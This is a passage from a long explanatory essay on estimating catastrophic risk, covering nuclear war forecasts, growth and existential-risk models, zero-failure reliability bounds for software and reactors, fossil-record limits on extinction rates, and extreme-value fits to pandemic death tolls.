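With a risk proportional to 1/n, catastrophe is eventually certain, yet the chance of surviving a billion years is about 98% and takes roughly 10<sup>301</sup> years to fall to a half. Near-term risk can also be high without making catastrophe certain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a scenario in which humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during 18 months of rapid development, after which the danger ends. Near-term risk is far higher there than in any column of the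 table, but the chance of never suffering that catastrophe is 25%.

Redundancy is one way to make a yearly risk fall. Eubanks imagines data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. The owner adds one drive a year and restores any that fail from the survivors. The chance of losing every drive in year n is 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time. If Eubanks's owner added one drive each time the data doubled in age, the yearly risk would be about 1/n, which is slightly too high for the data to have any chance of lasting forever. Adding drives slightly faster would give them a chance.

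Both results assume that the copies fail independently. Eubanks points out that if a comet or anything else has a constant chance of destroying all the copies at once, the probability of surviving forever is again zero, however many copies there are.

### Uncertainty about the hazard itself

Forecasters rarely know the hazard. Suppose someone has credence w that it is zero and credence 1 − w that it is a constant h. Her probability of survival is

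S(t) = w + (1 − w)e<sup>−ht</sup>,

which tends to w. With w at 20% and h at 0.1% a year, it is 49% over 1,000 years and 20% over 10,000, and it never falls below 20%.

The risk she should expect in a later year, given survival until then, keeps falling even though neither of the hazards she is considering changes. If civilisation lasts a long time, the hazard was probably zero. The average of the two hazards, 0.08% a year, is therefore correct only at the start. Treating it as constant gives a 45% chance of surviving 1,000 years, which is not far off, but a 0.03% chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is far too low.

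The limit can still be zero if she gives no single safe possibility any weight. Suppose she spreads her credence evenly over every constant hazard from zero to 0.2% a year. A hazard of exactly zero then has probability zero, like the midpoint of the dart line, and the probability of survival tends to zero, but slowly. After 10,000 years it is still 5%, about a thousand times what it would be with a known hazard of 0.1% a year.

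It is hard to believe that the hazard of nuclear war is exactly zero while the weapons exist, but the probability of long-run survival can still be above zero if the accumulated hazard is finite. If w is the credence that the hazard follows the path that falls by 1% a year, the probability of long-run survival tends to about 0.9w. Anyone who says that eventual catastrophe has a probability of one must therefore give zero credence to every path with a finite accumulated hazard, which goes against Cromwell's rule.

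### Is nuclear war inevitable?

According to the political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the British novelist C. P. Snow, who was trained in science, thought in 1960 that it was "a mathematical certainty" that a nuclear war would break out within ten years. Snow's *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* makes a narrower claim, that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off" through accident, folly or madness. This is a milder outcome than nuclear war, and the prediction is conditional on there being no agreement to stop nuclear tests, an accelerating arms race between the superpowers, and the spread of bombs to China and several other states. The superpowers and Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963, so the decade that followed Snow's prediction was not a clean test of it.

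Snow supports the prediction with what he calls a statistical truth, that if enough states make enough bombs, some will blow up. A persistent hazard would make this true eventually, but the hazard must also be high for it to happen within ten years. For a 99% probability within ten years, the accumulated hazard must reach 4.6, which means a chance of about 37% every year. The possibility of accident or madness doesn't show that the yearly chance is anywhere near that high.

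Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, compares the repeated risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette. A player who spins a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and pulls the trigger every day will soon be dead. With 600 chambers he can expect to live a hundred times as long, but he still dies if he keeps playing. Hellman holds that civilisation likewise runs a small risk with every small war, false alarm and computer fault, and that over a century these risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable". He adds that freezing or halving the arsenals would not change this.

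Hellman's argument assumes, as he says, that the present course continues. His claim about the risk "over a century" also requires a particular annual rate. A hazard of 1% a year gives a 63% risk over a century, and 3% a year gives 95%. Halving the 3% hazard would lower the century's risk from 95% to 78%, so dismissing partial measures makes sense only if one considers the limit and ignores the risk by any earlier date. In a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman was more cautious. He ruled out one in a million a year as too low, but he estimated the risk only for the coming year because major events will change it appreciably over very long periods.

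Nye objects that the coin-flip picture assumes independent probabilities. He says the risk of war was lower in 1963 because it had been higher in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides. This is a good objection to assuming a constant hazard, but dependence alone doesn't make the accumulated hazard finite. If leaders are careful for a decade after every crisis and then relax, the total keeps growing without limit. The probability of eventual war stays below one only if the lessons accumulate enough to keep that total finite.

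Nye also repeats a calculation that abolitionists use, in which a 1% chance of war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. At a constant rate, the chance of war after 8,000 years would be about 87%, and it would take more than 18,000 years to reach 99%. Abolitionists also argue that halving the risk every year never brings it to zero. The yearly risk does stay above zero, but if it starts at 1%, the total risk over all time is only about 2%.

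Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, calculate the probability that nuclear war ever occurs, given a starting yearly risk and a reduction each year. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, that probability stays below one, whatever the starting risk. If the risk never falls, or if the proportion cut shrinks at a constant rate, the probability goes to one. Shrinking cuts fail because the yearly risk levels off above zero. For example, if the first cut is 20% and each later cut is four-fifths the size of the one before, the yearly risk never goes below about 35% of its starting value, so the probability that war has occurred approaches one over time.

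Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated that if the yearly risk starts at 1% and each year falls to 80% of its previous value, the probability of nuclear war ever happening is 5%. Nye thinks people "can live moral lives with that probability". The calculation is right, but its premise is very demanding, because the annual risk would have to fall to about one in seven million after 50 years. Nye's article opens with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, which gives little reason to think the risk is falling this steadily.

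### Economic growth and permanent safety

Economists have used the convergence condition to ask whether slowing technology would make humanity safer. In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the hazard of man-made extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, depends only on the level of technology and is above zero at every level. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if advancing technology drives the hazard towards zero fast enough. In that case, speeding up every technology equally lowers the total risk, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level.

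This model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so the paper adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety. New technology makes the world more dangerous if the planner does nothing, but it also makes people richer, so a little more consumption is worth less compared with staying alive. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is above one, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and survival is possible. When γ equals one, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow to make survival possible. When γ is below one, the hazard levels off above zero.

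In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, leaving about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. In Eubanks's terms, that is about 430 years at risk. Jumping ten years ahead would raise the 65% by only about 0.7 percentage points.

They chose some of these values to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not an estimate of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version, calls that version's hazard equation "a vast simplification" and says there is little empirical evidence for it. The newer model uses a different equation, but survival still depends on assumed parameters. For example, if safety measures can't keep up with the dangers that technology adds, catastrophe is unavoidable unless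 consumption falls to zero, even when γ is above one.

The claim that stagnation is fatal assumes that existing technology remains dangerous for as long as people have it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, and contrast it with transition risk, which comes from developing something new and ends when development stops. Stagnation would be safe if all risk were transition risk, but nuclear weapons make that hard to believe. Even so, the hazard in a stagnant world might fall over time. Treaties or better habits of command might produce the yearly cuts that Avenhaus and colleagues describe, without any new technology. Stagnation makes catastrophe certain only if such improvements are too small or too slow to keep the accumulated hazard finite.

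Even the favourable case does not guarantee permanent survival, because the model leaves out natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the long-run record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. A constant hazard at that upper bound would leave about a 99% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years but no chance of surviving forever.

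## What a record without catastrophe shows

The upper limit of one in 870,000 a year on the probability of natural extinction comes from a long record in which the event never happened. Engineers have the same kind of evidence when they assess a reactor or an aircraft that has never failed. A clean record is strong evidence against a high failure rate, which would probably have produced a failure by now, but it is almost no evidence against a very low one.

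### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a machine has come through n trials without failing. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the value of p at which the record would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck, set this expression equal to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% zero-failure bound is about 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. Each further success lowers the bound, but no finite number of successes brings it to zero.

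*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but nobody can calculate that probability without a prior.

The same formula works for hours or centuries. Some critical aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this at 95% confidence, a tester needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing a hundred copies at once would still take about 3,420 years. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the upper bound on its risk of extinction is 3/2,000, or 0.15% a century.

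### Laplace's rule and perfect safety

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a prior that treats every value of p from zero to one as equally likely. His rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial fails after n trials without a failure. For 2,000 centuries of survival, that is about a 0.05% chance of catastrophe in the next century. This estimate is a third of the zero-failure bound, which is consistent with it because the bound is an upper limit.

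Laplace's prior has a large effect when the record is short. With no record, the rule gives a 50% chance of failure on the first trial, whether that trial lasts an hour or a century. After n trials without failure, the chance of surviving m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This tends to zero as m grows because the prior, like any even spread over possible failure rates, assigns zero probability to perfect safety.

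Suppose instead that an assessor gives a 50% credence to p = 0 and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1. A perfect machine is certain to pass all n trials, while an imperfect one passes them all with an average probability of 1/(n + 1). A record of n passes therefore multiplies the odds of perfection by n + 1, and the probability that the next trial fails drops to 1/(n + 2)<sup>2</sup>.

| Trials without failure | 95% zero-failure bound | Next failure, Laplace's rule | Next failure, 50% prior credence in perfection |
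|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 144 |
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 10,404 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 1,004,004 |

After 1,000 successes, the last two columns differ by a factor of about a thousand, only because their priors differ. The assessor's credence in perfection has reached 99.9%, but only because she assumed that an imperfect machine would probably fail often. If the only alternative to perfection were a failure rate of one in 100,000, a flawed machine would pass 1,000 trials 99% of the time, and the record would raise her credence in perfection only from 50% to 50.25%.

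### Software that must almost never fail

Two 1993 papers applied this reasoning to life-critical software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined the kinds of evidence an engineer might offer, including statistical testing, redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even in combination these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed how long the tests would take.

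Software fails because of flaws that are there from the start, not because it wears out. A program fails when an input triggers a flaw, so the failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail on at most one ten-hour mission in a billion. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is 114 years.

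Repairing bugs as they are found would take far too long to reach the target, because a bug that seldom causes a failure is also hard to find. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

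Redundancy can make failure much less likely if the redundant parts fail independently. In one design, separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution a second, the chance of failure in any hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be as high as 1%.

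Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programmers who work separately still make mistakes on the same cases.

Testing cannot establish independence at the level required either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, some pair would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If this actually happens once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably still reveal no joint failure. A tester who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

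Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message was still valid. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can feasibly collect.

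### Evidence from outside the test

Assessors usually know things about a system beyond its test results, such as how its designers worked or how similar systems have performed. Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with the tests, but it requires a prior over every possible failure rate, and few people can defend one in detail. When the tests contain no failures, the details of the prior that assessors can't defend may determine the result.

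Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only what she can justify, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose she is 90% confident, before any testing, that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours. She wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion. The most pessimistic prior puts 90% on a rate of exactly one in ten billion and the other 10% just above one in a billion, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. By the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, her confidence after n failure-free hours is at least

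0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b), where a = (1 − 10<sup>−10</sup>)<sup>n</sup> and b = (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>n</sup>.

Her confidence reaches 95% after about 830 million hours, or 95,000 years, compared with 342,000 years for the zero-failure bound. If she starts with 50% confidence, it takes about 373,000 years, longer than if she had used no prior knowledge. The method is more useful for modest targets. If the target were one failure in 10,000 demands, and she were 90% confident of a rate ten times lower, she would need about 8,300 failure-free demands instead of 30,000. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

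*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies an expert who makes a single claim about a system but is not certain of it. If the expert is 99% sure that the system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and can say nothing about the remaining 1%, the worst case is a 1% chance that the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 1.1%, about eleven times the figure in the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this pessimistic approach to the probability that software will run without failure.

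A different reply is to build part of the system so simply that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, take their example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant whose protection system has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, and its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

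Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that the backup is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and the backup can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Given the values of p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, "the main channel fails" and "the backup is imperfect" are therefore independent, and the system's probability of failure is at most p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>. This bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect backup as failing whenever the main channel does.

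Sizewell B's protection system was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. If p<sub>A</sub> is one in 1,000, p<sub>B</sub> can be at most one in 10,000, which requires justifying 99.99% confidence that the backup has no design faults. Formal proofs and thorough analysis can support such confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false.

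The assessor is also uncertain about p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that her beliefs about them will generally be linked. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that both design teams misunderstood the reactor. If they did, the main channel fails on 1% of demands and the backup is certainly flawed. Otherwise, neither ever fails. Her average value is then 0.1% for p<sub>A</sub> and 10% for p<sub>B</sub>, and multiplying these gives one in 10,000. The correct bound is 10% of 1%, or one in 1,000. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues examine a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

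### How long humans have survived

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fossil record of how long humanity has survived to estimate how high the extinction risk from all natural causes together could be. Survival time reflects even hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up the known hazards would leave out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant extinction rate. Their baseline was one in 100 million a year, a rate at which humanity would almost certainly have survived to the present. They then found the rates at which that survival would be only a tenth or a millionth as likely.

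| Record of survival | Years | Yearly rate at a tenth of the likelihood | Yearly rate at a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figure of one in 870,000 depends on the two most generous choices in the table. The first is to include earlier species of *Homo* in the human record, although most of them died out. The second is to exclude only rates at which the chance of survival would have been roughly one in ten or less. The 95% zero-failure bound for the same two million years is about one in 670,000.

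Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their results against four other kinds of evidence. Estimates of the mammal extinction rate go up to 1.8 per million species-years, or one in 560,000 a year. The typical human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in six million years. There have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

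All of this is consistent with the limits of one in 14,000 and one in 87,000. The highest mammal estimate is above the tightest limit, one in 870,000, so that limit holds only if humans are safer than the mammals behind the estimate. Humans may well be safer, since they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material need not threaten human extinction. The largest of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. The frequency of such eruptions therefore need not conflict with the limits on the extinction rate, even though a recent estimate puts it at one every 17,000 years, which is more frequent than one in 87,000 and close to the loosest limit of one in 14,000.

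### When only survivors can examine the record

If a cosmic disaster sterilised a typical planet every 10,000 years, a universe with enough planets would still contain a few that had escaped by luck. Anyone studying the history of life in that universe would have to live on one of those planets, and would find that life there had never been wiped out. Observers in a safe universe would find the same. Because observers are certain to see an unbroken history of life in either universe, seeing one does not change the odds that they live in the safe universe rather than the dangerous one.

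Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, use this selection effect to reject the argument that cosmic disasters must be rare because life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years. To put an upper bound on the risk, they use the date Earth formed, because observers in a dangerous universe would probably find a different date.

Their calculation starts with simulations of how many habitable planets formed at each time after the Big Bang. If disasters strike at random, once every τ years on average, a region of space escapes them for t years with probability e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. They multiply the number of planets that formed at each time t by this factor to find when an observer's planet is likely to have formed. When τ is short, the factor is so much larger for early planets that nearly all observers live on them. The time observers take to evolve is unknown,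 but it doesn't affect the result because it reduces the numbers for early and late planets in the same proportion.

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ, the average time between sterilising disasters, were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late, and if it were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom use this to derive a limit of roughly one sterilising disaster per billion years, and from that a limit on the risk from particle accelerators. They estimate that uncertainties in planet formation could change the results by about 20%, which hardly matters on a human timescale.

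Many disasters would leave other traces. For example, no other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and observers on Earth could have survived to see it if one had. The dating argument is needed mainly for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive.

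Researchers disagree about how much selection effects distort the record of human survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom drew attention to the problem in a 2010 paper on the "anthropic shadow". If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that can date its own fossils will find a long record of survival, even if most species of that kind go extinct early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the record is still informative if science could have arrived early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, and science arrives by chance after a million years on average. The few species that develop science before dying out do so after about 1,000 years, so their records are short, and a record of 200,000 years is strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. In their model with a single chance step to science, the selection effect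 raises the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slow that step is on average.

The result changes if science takes a fixed time to develop. If every species needs 195,000 years to reach it, a record of 200,000 years shows only that the species survived the last 5,000, and very high extinction rates remain possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because similar advances came at such different times in different places. Advanced tools and art appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. However, art and tools are not science, and all these communities belonged to one species.

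The argument therefore depends on how improbable early science was. The selection effect could hide an average of one extinction every 10,000 years only if early science were less likely than surviving 200,000 years at that rate, and the odds of surviving that long are one in hundreds of millions. The record of other mammals is also useful, because most of their extinctions would not have prevented humans from doing science.

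### Independent trials and unchanged conditions

A thousand successes are weaker evidence of safety if the trials were not independent. Suppose an engineer tests a machine 1,000 times in batches of ten and sees no failures, but conditions within a batch are so similar that the machine passes or fails all ten trials together. She has only 100 independent trials, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give.

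The failure rate may also change while the record grows. Manufacturers of self-driving cars keep updating the software during road tests and move the cars to new cities. Zhao and colleagues mention a target of one death in ten billion miles. Showing that a car meets this target at 95% confidence would take 30 billion miles without a death. In 2020 Waymo's self-driving cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. After a major update, those miles are evidence about the new failure rate only to the extent that the assessor can justify a link between it and the old one.

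For human extinction, the limits in the table apply to the average risk over the whole record, and they extend to the future only if the risk has stayed constant or fallen. An average over 200,000 years can be very low even if the risk rose sharply in the last century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their loosest limit. Both inputs are guesses, but they are consistent with the fossil record.

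Modern conditions can also make natural hazards worse. For example, air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally. The old record still gives some information about such hazards, because anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease at one in 1,000 a year must explain how modern life has made it at least 14 times as large as the loosest limit allows.

The relevant record for a new technology starts when people first use it. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If we treat each year since then as an independent trial with the same risk, 77 years without a nuclear war give a 95% upper bound of about 3.8% on the annual risk. At that rate, the probability of a nuclear war within a century would be 98%, so the record rules out very little.

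According to *Extinction of the human species*, further breakthroughs are likely to make even more devastating weapons possible. For a weapon that nobody has built, n is zero, so the zero-failure bound does not rule out any failure rate below 100%.

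## Estimating events more extreme than any observed

No epidemic has killed half of humanity, but about thirty have killed more than 100,000 people. A count of years without catastrophe leaves out these smaller disasters, although their sizes show how quickly epidemics become rarer as they get deadlier. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, fits a curve to the largest observations and extends it beyond the record. This gives an estimate of the risk, whereas a count of years without catastrophe gives only an upper bound. The estimate is good only if the same curve also describes events larger than any observed.

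### Fitting the tail

The analyst first chooses a high threshold u and discards every observation below it. For a large class of distributions, the amounts by which the remaining observations exceed u follow nearly the same formula once u is high enough, whatever the distribution looks like lower down. This formula is the generalised Pareto distribution. Given that an observation exceeds u, the probability that it does so by more than y is

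(1 + ξy/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>.

The parameter σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ, the tail index, determines how slowly the probability falls. If ξ is negative, no observation can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e<sup>−y/σ</sup>, and each increase of σ in y divides the probability by e. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ, so an event ten times as large is 10<sup>α</sup> times as rare. When α is one or less, the mean is infinite.

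Engineers often want a return level, which is the value that observations exceed on average once in T years. If observations exceed u on average λ times a year, the T-year return level is

u + σ((λT)<sup>ξ</sup> − 1)/ξ.

Suppose a river rises above 5 metres once a year on average and σ is half a metre. The thousand-year level is 6.9 metres if ξ is −0.2, 8.5 metres if it is zero and 12.5 metres if it is 0.2. With 100 floods above the threshold, which would take about a century to record, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, barely small enough to distinguish these three values of ξ.

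According to *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025), the main condition for extrapolating is that the distribution of suitably rescaled excesses over a threshold converges to the generalised Pareto form as the threshold approaches the highest possible value. Nobody can check this beyond the data, so analysts look for a threshold above which the fit stays stable. A low threshold includes ordinary events that may follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves few observations. The standard method also assumes that the events are independent and that their distribution does not change over time.

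Pacifici and colleagues applied the method to 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. The worst 5% of losses made up 64% of the total. The researchers estimate a 95% probability that a loss in the worst 1% would fall between about €5 billion and €37 billion. The largest daily loss on record was about €35 billion, so this range extends only slightly beyond experience, whereas forecasts of global catastrophe have to go much further.

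### How the exponent changes the answer

Suppose losses above a threshold follow an exact power law. The table gives the probability that such a loss reaches various multiples of the threshold.

| Exponent α | 10 times the threshold | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

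At 10 times the threshold, the highest estimate is 10 times the lowest, and at 1,000 times the threshold it is 1,000 times the lowest. Most of the observations lie near the threshold, where the three curves are hardest to distinguish.

The standard error of a fitted exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of observations. If 25 losses give an exponent of 1.5, its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, which includes every exponent in the table. Narrowing the interval to between 1.4 and 1.6 would take about 860 losses. Even then, the estimated probability of a loss 1,000 times the threshold would range from one in 16,000 to one in 63,000.

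### Two estimates for pandemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. The Black Death killed 137.5 million, almost two-fifths of the total. If the mean were finite, the largest event's share of the total would shrink towards zero as the record grew, but so far it has not.

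A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people has a tail index of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62. The fit was repeated on 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied at random by up to 20%. The tail index stayed above one every time, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. Moderate errors in old death tolls therefore hardly affect the estimate, but the standard error of 0.52 also reflects how few large epidemics there have been, and varying the same data cannot reduce that uncertainty.

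Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, argues that the data do not establish a power law. He fitted the same 72 death tolls with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. Its tail eventually falls faster than any power law, and its mean is finite. Samples he drew from this distribution showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. The fitted power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the threshold, as it would if the tolls were log-normal. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics.

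Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a different measure and a shorter period. They listed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how outbreaks ended. They knew the duration and death toll of 182. For each of these they calculated the intensity, meaning the share of the world's population killed per year. The fitted tail index was 1.40, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71.

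To turn intensities into yearly probabilities, they also needed the number of epidemics a year, which had varied ninefold. Using the number recorded between 2000 and 2019, they estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as the influenza of 1918–1920 now occurs once in about 880 years on average, with a 95% interval of 730 to 1,081 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, such an epidemic would occur once in 292 years on average.

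These corrected figures come from *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The original paper gave 400 years, with an interval of 332 to 489. The new estimate is far outside that interval, which covered only the effect of varying each historical figure at random by up to 50%. The interval did not account for a mistake in the calculation or a possible difference in the shape of the tail.

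Marani and colleagues assume that COVID-19 would have killed people eight times as fast without lockdowns and other restrictions. The correction also lowers their widely quoted probability of an epidemic that intense within a century from 38% to 17%, although the summary box on the paper's first page still gives 38%. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was, the corrected average interval is 129 years, equivalent to a 54% chance within a century.

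### Limits on the size of a disaster

Death tolls cannot have an infinite mean, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. A cap on the toll makes the mean finite, but if the tail is fat, the mean still depends heavily on the cap. Suppose the death tolls of epidemics that kill at least 800,000 people follow a power law with exponent 0.5. If we count any toll above eight billion as eight billion, the mean is about 159 million. With a cap of four billion, it is 112 million. With an exponent of 2, the mean is about 1.6 million under either cap.

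Cirillo and Taleb build the cap into their fit. They replace each death toll Y with

L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lowest toll they consider and H is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020. This hardly changes the tolls in the record. The Black Death's 137.5 million, for example, becomes about 139 million. But as Y approaches the whole population, the transformed value goes to infinity, so an unbounded distribution can describe it. After fitting the transformed data, they convert the result back into deaths and obtain what they call the shadow mean. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths it is 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. The record's average is lower because it contains none of the very rare, very large epidemics that the fitted tail includes.

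With a tail index of 1.62, the same fit implies that about one in 240 epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would kill more than half of humanity. Epidemics above the 200,000 threshold have occurred about once a century, so the average wait would be about 24,000 years. But a 95% interval for the tail index runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. If we hold the scale parameter fixed, the average wait is about 50 million years at the low end of that interval and 3,400 years at the high end. The estimate is therefore compatible with a negligible risk and with one of about 3% a century.

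Corral's log-normal distribution gives about one in 500 for the same event, about half the power law's figure. Whether the mean is infinite matters much less here than the uncertainty in the parameters, because the two curves differ mainly at death tolls larger than the world's population. In an earlier conference abstract, which predates their correction, Marani and colleagues estimated the average wait for a pandemic that kills most of humanity at under 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine would take a year to develop and begin distributing.

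World population caps a death toll by definition, but caps inferred from past events can be far too low. Before 2011, government assessments divided the plate boundary off Japan's north-east coast into segments and put the largest expected earthquake in the area off Miyagi at about magnitude 8. On 11 March 2011 several segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake, which released about 32 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8. The tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. It reached 13 to 15 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose owner had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

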